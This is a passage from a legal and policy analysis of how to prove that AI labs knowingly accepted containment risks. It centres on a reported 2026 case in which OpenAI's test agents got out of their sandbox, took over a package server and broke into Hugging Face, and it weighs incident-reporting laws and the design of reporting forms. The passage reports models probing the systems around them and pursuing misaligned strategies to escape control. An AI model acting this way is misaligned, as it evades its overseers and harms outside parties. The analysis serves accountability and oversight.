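The threat of punitive damages can discourage internal reporting. The invented laboratory has a 2% chance of a $50 million escape on each run. If it has to pay for any escape, and good internal reporting would cut the chance to 1%, reporting saves $500,000 in expected damages per run. But after an escape, the victim's lawyers would find the reports. If there were then a 50% chance that jurors, who know how things turned out, would decide that the managers ignored the warnings and award $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost would be 1% × 50% × $100 million, or $500,000, which cancels the saving. If the award would be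 larger than that, the laboratory saves money by leaving its managers uninformed.

The doctrine of wilful blindness applies to a manager who tells staff not to report, but not to a company that never arranged for them to report. Such a company benefits most under the *Tesco* rule, and it still benefits to some extent under section 250.

Collective knowledge would end the advantage of keeping teams apart, but it would favor companies that don't look for problems. OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff who noticed things, so a court could combine what many employees knew. Anthropic had records of three incidents that no one had read, so until its review a court would have found almost no knowledge to combine. Perrier's score has a similar flaw if it counts only the procedures a company already has, because a company could then reduce what it is held to know by setting up fewer procedures. Perrier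 avoids this in one example by attributing to a bank what it could have learned from a fraud-detection system it never installed. That may be fair to the bank, but it is a judgment about what the bank should have done, which is the ordinary question in negligence.

The law could remove the reward by penalising the failure to pass on a warning, whatever anyone understood the warning to mean. Section 12.4 of the Australian Code does part of this. So does a 2023 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery involving McDonald's, which held that a company's officers, as well as its directors, must report serious warning signs upwards. Slabe's proposed offence would go further, since a conviction would not depend on anybody's knowledge. A court could also treat flagrant organisational indifference as equal to recklessness. That would close the gap in punishment, but a company could then be found reckless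 when nobody there had consciously taken the risk.

California could close the gap in its own agreement by requiring OpenAI to tell the Safety and Security Committee about every escape, whether or not the for-profit's board hears of it. OpenAI also says it will specify who can authorize restoring activity after an incident. If that person had to read every earlier report of an escape before approving a restart, at least one person would know what the separate teams had seen. The approver should be senior, because an on-call engineer would take the blame without the power to delay the tests.

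## What evidence would show that a lab knowingly accepted the risk

OpenAI is not known to have required anyone to read the earlier reports before approving the July restart. An investigator who suspects recklessness therefore needs other evidence that someone involved in that decision saw the danger to outsiders and doubted the repairs.

Evidence that a lab knowingly accepted a risk is hard to recognise because careless and reckless labs leave many of the same traces. Both have alerts in their logs, worried employees and published warnings about AI. A piece of evidence helps only if it is more common at labs that knew of the risk than at labs that merely should have known.

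### Six kinds of evidence, strongest first

A **risk acceptance record** is a dated document that names a risk, the safeguards relied on and the person who approved going ahead. Companies often call it a waiver when it lets a team depart from a rule. The approver might have signed without reading, as people do with routine forms, but a reply in which the approver asked about the risk would rule that out. Even then, the record proves only that the lab knowingly accepted the risk. If it also gives a good reason for taking the risk, it may be the lab's best defence against a charge of recklessness.

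An overruled warning can be evidence that a manager knowingly accepted the risk. But managers often hear objections that turn out to be wrong, and the manager may have honestly thought this one was mistaken. Investigators can usually tell from the manager's reply. "We have closed that route" suggests honest disagreement, while "you may be right, but we can't wait" is close to an admission. Investigators should also find out how many other warnings the manager received that month, since someone who gets fifty may not have taken this one in.

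Some labs decide in advance which test results will make them stop or add safeguards. Carrying on regardless after such a result is evidence that a lab knowingly accepted the risk, because it defined the danger before it had any reason to play it down. But the person who approved the work may never have seen the result, or staff may have thought the test was faulty. The distribution list would show whether the approver was sent the result, and getting the same result from a repeat test would make it harder to defend the belief that the test was faulty.

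**Refusing a safeguard because of cost or schedule** is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers propose more precautions than any company could adopt, so careful labs refuse some too, often because another safeguard seems to do the same job. The written proposal matters more than the refusal. If it described how a model could get out and what damage might follow, the manager who turned it down knew what risk the safeguard was meant to address.

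**An earlier similar incident** can be evidence that the lab knowingly accepted the risk, but the people responsible may have thought they had fixed the problem, or a different team may have dealt with it. To rule these out, an investigator would need to know who received the incident report and whether anyone questioned the repair. If a second repair also failed, it is much harder to believe that the lab was still confident it had fixed the problem.

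General public statements about danger are weak evidence that a lab knowingly accepted a risk. Nearly every leading lab makes them, so they barely distinguish one lab from another. They may also refer to future systems or, as Klonick suspects, serve partly as advertising. An internal document that applied the warning to the particular test would be much better evidence, and it would make the public statement almost unnecessary.

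A system's design can also be evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine how an AI system works to trace fault back to the people behind it. Courts would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The safety architecture is useful for judging negligence, because a court can compare it with what a reasonable developer would have built. It is weaker evidence of what anyone knew, except when a company built a safeguard and then left it switched off, as OpenAI did with its monitors. Somebody must have understood the danger to build the safeguard, but an investigator would still have to show that whoever left it off did too.

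### An invented example

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is the chance of finding it if the laboratory knew of the risk, divided by the chance of finding it if the laboratory did not. It measures how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a laboratory knew of a containment risk, and then finds a signed waiver. If half of the laboratories that knew would have such a waiver, but only one in twenty of those that did not, a waiver is 10 times as likely when the laboratory knew (0.5 ÷ 0.05). Finding one therefore multiplies the odds by 10, to 10 to 4, or 71%. A second, independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the laboratory knew doubles the odds to 20 to 4, or 83%.

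Courts do not attach official percentages to the higher standards of proof, so the table uses 75% and 95% as rough stand-ins. It gives the combined likelihood ratio the investigator would need to reach each one from starting odds of 1 to 4.

| Standard of proof | Probability assumed | Ratio needed | Waiver alone (71%) | Waiver and second item (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Over 50% | Over 4 | Met | Met |
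| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 12 | Not met | Met |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 76 | Not met | Not met |

The second item is weak, but it raises the probability above the standard that California requires for punitive damages, so it matters whether the item is independent of the first. Suppose it is an email in which an engineer mentions that the waiver exists. Anyone who has found the waiver would expect such emails whether or not the approver understood the risk, so the probability stays at 71%. If the email adds a little, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 2, the probability rises to 73%, which is still below the standard.

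The error grows quickly with more items. Five independent items with a ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 71% to almost 99%. If all five repeat what one person said, they count as one item, and the probability should rise only to 83%. An investigator who missed this could treat one employee's suspicion as proof beyond reasonable doubt because five colleagues had passed it on.

The starting odds matter just as much. An investigator who begins at even odds reaches 95% after considering the waiver and the second item. Hindsight bias can raise the starting odds.

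Failing to find a waiver is also evidence, because on the same figures half of the labs that knew would have no waiver, compared with 95% of the others. A thorough search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the lab knew from 20% to about 12%. This holds only if the search would have found a waiver had one existed, so reading what the company chose to publish is not enough.

### The pressure test on the *Deepwater Horizon*

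The 2010 blowout on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. Earlier that evening, the crew had run a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure in the well to check that it would stay sealed once they removed the heavy drilling fluid. Two pipes connected to the well should have shown the same pressure, but one showed none and the other about 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the seal was leaking.

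The crew thought that fluid pressing on a rubber seal had produced the reading, which they called the bladder effect. BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted the test as a success. Vidrine also discussed the test by telephone with a BP engineer on shore, who said that the two readings could not differ if the test was properly arranged, but neither man stopped the work.

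In September 2014, after a trial without a jury, the federal judge Carl Barbier ruled that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. He relied on the misread test and a series of earlier decisions, many of which had saved time or money. He found that together they showed a conscious disregard of known risks. Under the Clean Water Act, the finding raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. Barbier later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels for calculating the penalty, so the maximum rose from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled the penalty for $5.5 billion, more than it could have owed without the finding.

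The criminal cases against the supervisors, however, produced no manslaughter convictions. A grand jury charged each of them in 2012 with 22 counts of manslaughter. Courts threw out half the counts because the statute was written for people who run ships and did not cover the two men's jobs. Prosecutors dropped the rest in December 2015 after concluding they could not prove gross negligence. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge.

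The pressure test resembles a breached threshold, and like that kind of evidence it left room for an innocent explanation, in this case the bladder effect. The supervisors were on the rig themselves, so it is hard to believe they expected a blowout. The judge needed only a preponderance of the evidence and could add up decisions from across the company, while the prosecutors had to prove each man's own fault beyond reasonable doubt. Cases against a laboratory could end the same way, with heavy penalties for the company and no conviction of anyone who approved the run.

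### Warnings about the *Titan*

In June 2023, the submersible *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*. All five people aboard died, including Stockton Rush, the pilot and chief executive of OceanGate, which operated the submersible. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation found in its August 2025 report that the deaths had been preventable.

The OceanGate case has more of the stronger kinds of evidence than the BP case. In 2018, the company's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, gave management a written list of safety defects, and OceanGate fired him. In 2022, people aboard the company's submersible, the *Titan*, heard a loud bang at the end of a dive, and sensors on the hull recorded a change afterwards. OceanGate did not act on the data, left the *Titan* outdoors over the winter and took passengers down again the next year. The Coast Guard also found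 that the company had used the threat of firing to keep staff from raising concerns.

OceanGate replaced the hull after Lochridge's inspection, so his list is better evidence of how Rush treated warnings than of what Rush knew about the hull that failed. The sensor data came from that hull, but an investigator would have to show that Rush understood them.

The Coast Guard concluded that Rush was negligent and could have faced criminal charges if he had survived. It did not need to decide whether he was reckless, because the offence it considered, neglect by a ship's officer that causes death, does not require awareness of the risk.

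Rush's presence on board is the best evidence in his favour. It suggests that he did not expect the hull to fail on that dive, although people sometimes knowingly risk their own lives, and he may have seen a danger and badly underestimated it. Passengers had signed waivers that mentioned the possibility of death, but these show only that the company knew the dives were dangerous in general, so they belong with the public statements near the bottom of the ranking. A risk acceptance record would have been a document in which Rush approved another dive despite the change in the hull.

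Rush received the warnings, ran the company and piloted the vessel, so nobody had to combine the knowledge of several employees. Combining that knowledge would be the main difficulty at OpenAI.

### Whether jurors can tell the levels apart

Clear evidence of what a manager was thinking is of limited use if jurors put that state of mind in the wrong legal category. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary Americans can apply the Model Penal Code's categories of mental state. The researchers wrote 30 short stories about a man called John who causes some harm, each in five versions that differed only in John's state of mind. In the reckless version of one story, John drops planks on a bike trail and leaves them there, aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit them.

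In the main sorting experiment, 201 people each read 30 scenarios, with the definitions in front of them, and chose the definition that fitted each scenario. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Recklessness was the hardest to identify, although the scenarios practically stated what John was thinking. Nine criminal law professors sorted the same scenarios with 84% accuracy, so the wording was probably not the main problem.

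Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. Without definitions, their ratings for the knowing and reckless versions differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 stories, and in one of those they punished recklessness more. Reading the definitions did not help. But they tended to punish negligence less than recklessness, which is the distinction that matters most for OpenAI. People seem to sense that difference even when they choose the wrong name for the mental state.

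Actual jurors hear from lawyers and discuss the case with one another, which may help them sort mental states more accurately. They also have to work out the defendant's thoughts from logs and emails, which is harder than reading about John. A follow-up study, *Decoding Guilty Minds*, was more encouraging and found that people eligible for jury service apply the categories largely as the Code assumes. But they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge. Jurors who decided that OpenAI was reckless might therefore want to convict it of an offence that requires intent. A court could reduce both problems by putting narrower questions on the verdict form, such as whether the manager read the warning before approving the run and whether they believed it.

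### What is public about OpenAI and Anthropic

The evidence would need to show what people at OpenAI knew when testing resumed on 7 July, and what people at Anthropic knew before the company began reviewing its records on 23 July.

| Kind of evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance record | None public | None public | OpenAI's approval of 7 July; Anthropic's approval of its contractor's setup |
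| Overruled warning | Emails from two employees about monitoring | None public | The full emails, with dates and recipients |
| Breached threshold | California alleges a breach of the monitoring policy | None public | Any earlier assessment of the models against a threshold |
| Refused safeguard | Executives' reply to the same emails | None public | Why OpenAI left its monitors off and why Anthropic did not check the connection |
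| Earlier incident | Server takeover found on 5 July, with signs in May and June | Break-ins from April that nobody had noticed | Who at OpenAI received each report |
| Public statements | Many | Many | Internal documents applying them to these tests |

The emails are the most damaging evidence so far. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a *New York Times* story, two employees wrote to top executives months before the intrusion because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the company to release the models on time. The employees say no further security measures followed.

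This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI forgot to extend its monitors to the July tests, because someone senior had heard that monitoring was inadequate and had replied with a release date. The exchange appears in two rows of the table, but an investigator should count it once. The same applies to the press coverage, since the outlets that repeated the *Times* story added no new witnesses.

Important details are missing. Nobody has said publicly whether the executives who answered the emails also approved the restart. 杨 (2026) says in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman is less involved. 杨 also quotes OpenAI's reply that it takes every safety concern seriously and has internal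 channels for raising them. The emails may have been about different tests, since the executives were in a hurry to release models and the model behind most of the intrusion was never meant for release. The employees may also have worried about something other than an escape, such as theft of the models.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicts that the story will be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit and lead to high punitive damages. He compares it to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. In the leading California case, the evidence included Ford's own crash tests, in which the tank failed, and fixes that would have cost a few dollars per car. The emails show a company declining a precaution, but they are not known to contain anything like those crash tests. OpenAI's nearest equivalent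 was the server takeover, which its staff discovered after the emails. The comparison with Ford would be good if the same executives learned of the takeover before the restart.

The threshold decisions that have become public came too late to show what anyone knew on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in its upcoming model Astra and introduced new safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had said Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold and only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest cyber abilities. If Astra later escaped, this would be good evidence that OpenAI was aware of the risk. It would also be evidence of care, since OpenAI responded to the result.

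Anthropic is less culpable on this ranking, partly because it had looked at less. Its best evidence is the instruction telling its models that they had no internet access. Anthropic wrote this before anything had gone wrong, and it fits the company's claim that it believed the machines were disconnected. It is not conclusive, because testers sometimes tell models untrue things. OpenAI has not published its equivalent instruction. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. If that prompt told them not to leave the sandbox, someone at OpenAI had probably thought that they might.

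Anthropic will find it harder to plead ignorance after a future containment failure, because in August it published a risk report covering an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that staff already used the model heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. That comes close to a public record of accepting the risk. If Model 2 escaped, investigators would know which risks Anthropic had considered and which safeguards it had relied on, and would mainly need to find out whether it had followed them.

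### What frightened employees can prove

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that those models have proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will put profit before safety.

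The article appeared on 24 November, so it provides almost no evidence about the restart in July. It could matter a great deal in judging the next escape, because executives at both companies can now hardly claim they hadn't heard that their own staff doubt the containment of their newest models.

The article is still weaker evidence than a warning that someone overruled. Its sources are anonymous, and it does not connect their fears to a particular test or to a message that a named executive received. The number of sources shows that the worry is common, but the two dozen are colleagues who talk to one another every day, so their accounts are not independent. To prove that the lab knowingly accepted the risk, an investigator would need a dated message in which one of them told someone who approved a run what might go wrong with it.

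Several employees told Mills that their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks are. This complaint could help the executives, because it sounds more like negligence than recklessness. But a researcher named Marks, quoted by Fortune (2026) in September, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is true of the people who approve tests, they are aware of the danger, and the question becomes whether competition justifies the risk.

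The companies' replies are also evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Both replies show awareness of risk in general, as most public statements do. Anthropic's goes a little further because the spokesperson acknowledged that an unreleased model can be dangerous, and a containment failure is one way such a model could cause harm.

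### Evidence that points away from knowing acceptance

The repairs of 5 and 6 July support OpenAI's claim that it thought the problem was fixed. People who knowingly accepted the risk might have made some repairs for show, but OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer, an outside company that could ask questions.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. This is strong evidence that the people who made contact did not know OpenAI's agents were responsible. It is weaker evidence about what people knew at the restart, because someone can know that an escape is possible without suspecting that it has happened.

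OpenAI also put its own network at risk by resuming the tests. This suggests that it did not expect the worst outcome, just as Rush's decision to board the *Titan* suggests that he did not. The evidence would be more persuasive if the people who approved the restart were also responsible for the network, since managers can be relaxed about a risk that falls on another department.

Staff may also have misunderstood what kind of problem they had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and only later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That would explain why a patch seemed enough in early July. If the engineers had recognized that a model was persistently trying to get out, they should have expected it to look for another flaw.

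OpenAI says it found the clearest signs of such a tendency only afterwards, when it reviewed the models' written reasoning. During one training run, the model behind most of the intrusion had increasingly probed the systems around it, and the training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. The records OpenAI reviewed existed before 7 July, which helps to show what it could have found out, but they are evidence that it knew only if somebody had read them by then. Access logs showing who opened those files, and when, could confirm or refute OpenAI's account.

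Most of this favourable evidence comes from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company also chose the outside investigators and limited them to studying the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excludes the May sighting and probably the employees' emails. The lack of any known risk acceptance record is therefore very weak evidence in OpenAI's favour.

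Precautions added after a failure are weak evidence of whether a lab knowingly accepted the risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after their disclosures while they added monitoring and other safeguards. American courts generally do not let jurors treat such improvements as proof of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise put off making them. However, anyone who approved a similar test after these pauses knew that both companies had thought the old safeguards inadequate.

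## Designing incident reports without silencing those who report

Prosecutors want an incident report to show who knew of a danger and when, while safety engineers want people to admit mistakes quickly and expect them to stop doing so if what they say can be used in court. How far these aims conflict is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from aviation.

### Immunity for pilots and controllers

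In December 1974 a TWA jet descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

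NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
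- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The scheme therefore tests for fault, but it draws the line at deliberate rule-breaking rather than at recklessness. Marx's hospital worker, who knowingly labelled blood tubes in the wrong place because she saw no danger in it, would lose the waiver. A manager who restarted dangerous tests where no rule forbade it would not have committed a deliberate violation. The line is crude, but people can apply it to themselves. Pilots usually know whether they meant to break a rule, but few people could say whether a jury would call them reckless.

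NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that pilots will report on these terms, but not how many would have reported without them. Denmark comes closer to a test because it changed its law in 2001. Before then, Danish air-traffic controllers who reported their own errors risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. Parliament then made reporting mandatory and confidential, and protected controllers who reported within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Anyone who broke the confidentiality could be punished.

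Naviair, which runs Danish air-traffic control, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

An increase of about 65 times is too large to be due to chance, but the law changed several things at once. Some of the increase may have come from the new duty to report rather than the immunity, and some from the publicity or from controllers reporting smaller events than before. There was no comparison group, and the number of reports doesn't show how many accidents were avoided.

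Suppose one incident report in 50 described reckless conduct. At 15 reports a year, a prosecutor with full access would find such a case about once every three years. Prosecutors would lose very little by giving up that access if the alternative is that almost nobody writes anything down.

The Danish evidence supports protecting an engineer who admits having misread an alert, because the controllers were also individuals reporting their own mistakes. It gives much less support to protecting OpenAI from the consequences of what its own logs show. A company that must report an escape has lawyers, shareholders and a legal duty, and its reasons for silence are different from an individual's.

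### Why the intrusion fell outside California's law

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face intrusion without any AI law clearly requiring it to. The most relevant one was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

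1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

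Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its elements soon after the disclosure. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone or just used every means they had. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the harm was limited and financial. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome to an express exclusion for safety evaluations, but the exclusion is narrower than that and probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

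Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. This matches Arnold and Llerena's more doubtful reading. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier bill and signing this narrower one.

Arnold and Llerena's more general objection seems right. An investigator often needs a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or whether an escape signals a larger danger. SB 53 makes the company settle those questions before it has to report, and if it settles them in its own favour, nobody else learns that they came up.

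If the law had applied, the required report would have revealed little about anyone's state of mind. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer does not have to say what it knew beforehand. It has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

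Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is probably too little to get an honest report from a company with a lot to lose. If a candid report raised the chance of a $100 million punitive award by five percentage points, it would cost the company $5 million on average. That is five times the maximum fine for a single violation, so the fine would be cheaper even if the company were certain to be caught.

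If the aim is to encourage candour, the law also protects reports from the wrong readers. They are exempt from public-records requests, so journalists and victims cannot easily get them. But the attorney general may pass them to other agencies, and so can presumably obtain them, and nothing in the reporting section stops the state from using a report against the company or employee who supplied it. By contrast, Denmark protected its controllers from both the press and prosecutors.

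### Proposals to widen it

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that definition exactly, but the takeover of OpenAI's own package server, found on 5 July, fits it poorly because no other company was involved. A report about the takeover would have been far more useful than one about the intrusion, because the takeover came before the restart.

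Newsom then signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September, telling officials to recommend by mid-November how to extend SB 53's definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, released on 18 November, as wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, and a power to order a shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, and SB 53's definition was unchanged in early December. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California has yet to secure.

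"Loss of control" will be hard to define. The United States has had similar trouble defining which ordinary cyberattacks must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting them in 2022, but there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A duty to report whenever a model acts outside its assigned environment would be easier to apply, because staff can usually tell this from network records without deciding what the model was trying to do.

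### New York, Europe and Congress

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) confirms that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI. Arnold and Llerena found that both use California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably fall outside them too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a report within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. That period can start when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a laboratory cannot delay the report by declining to reach a conclusion. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

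The EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

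The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not. Signatories make an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, send updates at least every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. They also report patterns from earlier monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

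These duties may not have covered the July intrusion. They apply to models on the EU market, and most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Data theft also fits the Act's list of harms only loosely, unless the stolen data included personal data.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | First report due | Must the report state what was known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
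| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, with code of practice | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Partly: related near misses, but not who knew of them |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and it is still a bill. It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. This definition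 covers both negligent and reckless labs, since neither intends the escape. A developer could show that the definition was met without saying whether anyone had expected the escape, so the bill would need a separate requirement to disclose what the developer knew beforehand.

### A form that records who knew

None of these laws would require OpenAI to say who had heard about the May sighting before the restart. A better incident form could require that. It should collect facts from which somebody else can work out the lab's state of mind, rather than ask whether anyone was reckless. Nobody would admit to recklessness, and the person filling in the form may not know the word's legal meaning.

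Arnold and Llerena suggest a long list of questions that policymakers should want answered, including whether the developer had seen similar incidents before that should have made it aware of the risk. That question is aimed at negligence. To test for recklessness, the form also has to connect each warning to a person and a decision. Five items would do most of the work:

1. **Earlier related events.** For each one, the company gives the date it happened, the date staff first saw it, and the date they understood what it was.
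2. **Who was told, and when.** The company names the recipients by role, attaches the message, and says whether there is any sign that they read it.
3. **Safeguards switched off or left unused.** The company says who decided this, and the reason that person gave at the time.
4. **Who approved starting, continuing or restarting the work.** The company lists which of the earlier events that person had been told about, and any objections.
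5. **Near misses.** These are events that could have caused harm but did not, including failed attempts to get out.

The three dates in the first item matter because companies write reports after they have pieced events together. Separate dates would have removed the ambiguity in OpenAI's account of what its responders saw on 27 June.

The company should also have to distinguish between "nobody was told" and "we do not know who was told". The first answer, if true, is strong evidence against recklessness, but a company may give the second simply because it has not searched its email.

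Here is the form filled in for the July intrusion, using what OpenAI has made public.

| Item | What OpenAI could enter from its public account | What is still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier related events | Disallowed internet access, seen in late May; network scanning, alert on 27 June; server takeover, found on 5 July | When staff understood the first two |
| Who was told | Leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board | Whom the May team told; who received the June findings |
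| Safeguards off or unused | Cyber filters off, to measure the models' full ability; automated monitors not run | Who left the monitors off, and why |
| Who approved | On-call staff advised on 27 June that the run could continue; OpenAI approved new experiments on 7 July | The approver's role, what that person had been told, and any objections |
| Near misses | An agent's failed attempt to get out on 8 May; three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July | Whether anyone noticed them before the restart |

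The answers missing from the form would be more informative than the ones it contains. If the approver had been told of the May sighting and an engineer's objection, that would suggest recklessness, whereas if the May team had told nobody, that would suggest negligence, particularly poor arrangements for passing on warnings. A company has little reason to volunteer this information, so the law would have to require it.

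The form's deadline matters as much as its contents. Suppose California's 15-day reporting rule had applied whenever agents got out of their assigned environment. OpenAI's report on the server takeover would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. But even under California's rule, a report on the late-May sighting would have been due around 10 June, almost four weeks before the restart. Even if a state agency had done nothing with that report, OpenAI would have had to ask the May team what it had seen, and the answer would have been on file when someone came to approve new tests.

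Tying the deadline to the decision to restart would be better still. After any escape, the company would complete the form before resuming the work, and whoever approved the restart would sign it. A lie on the form would be far easier to prove than a belief reconstructed years later. But the restart may be urgent, for instance if the test is needed to repair a system in use. The company could then be allowed to restart with an incomplete form, as long as the approver listed what was missing. That list would also be good evidence of what the approver knew about the gaps.

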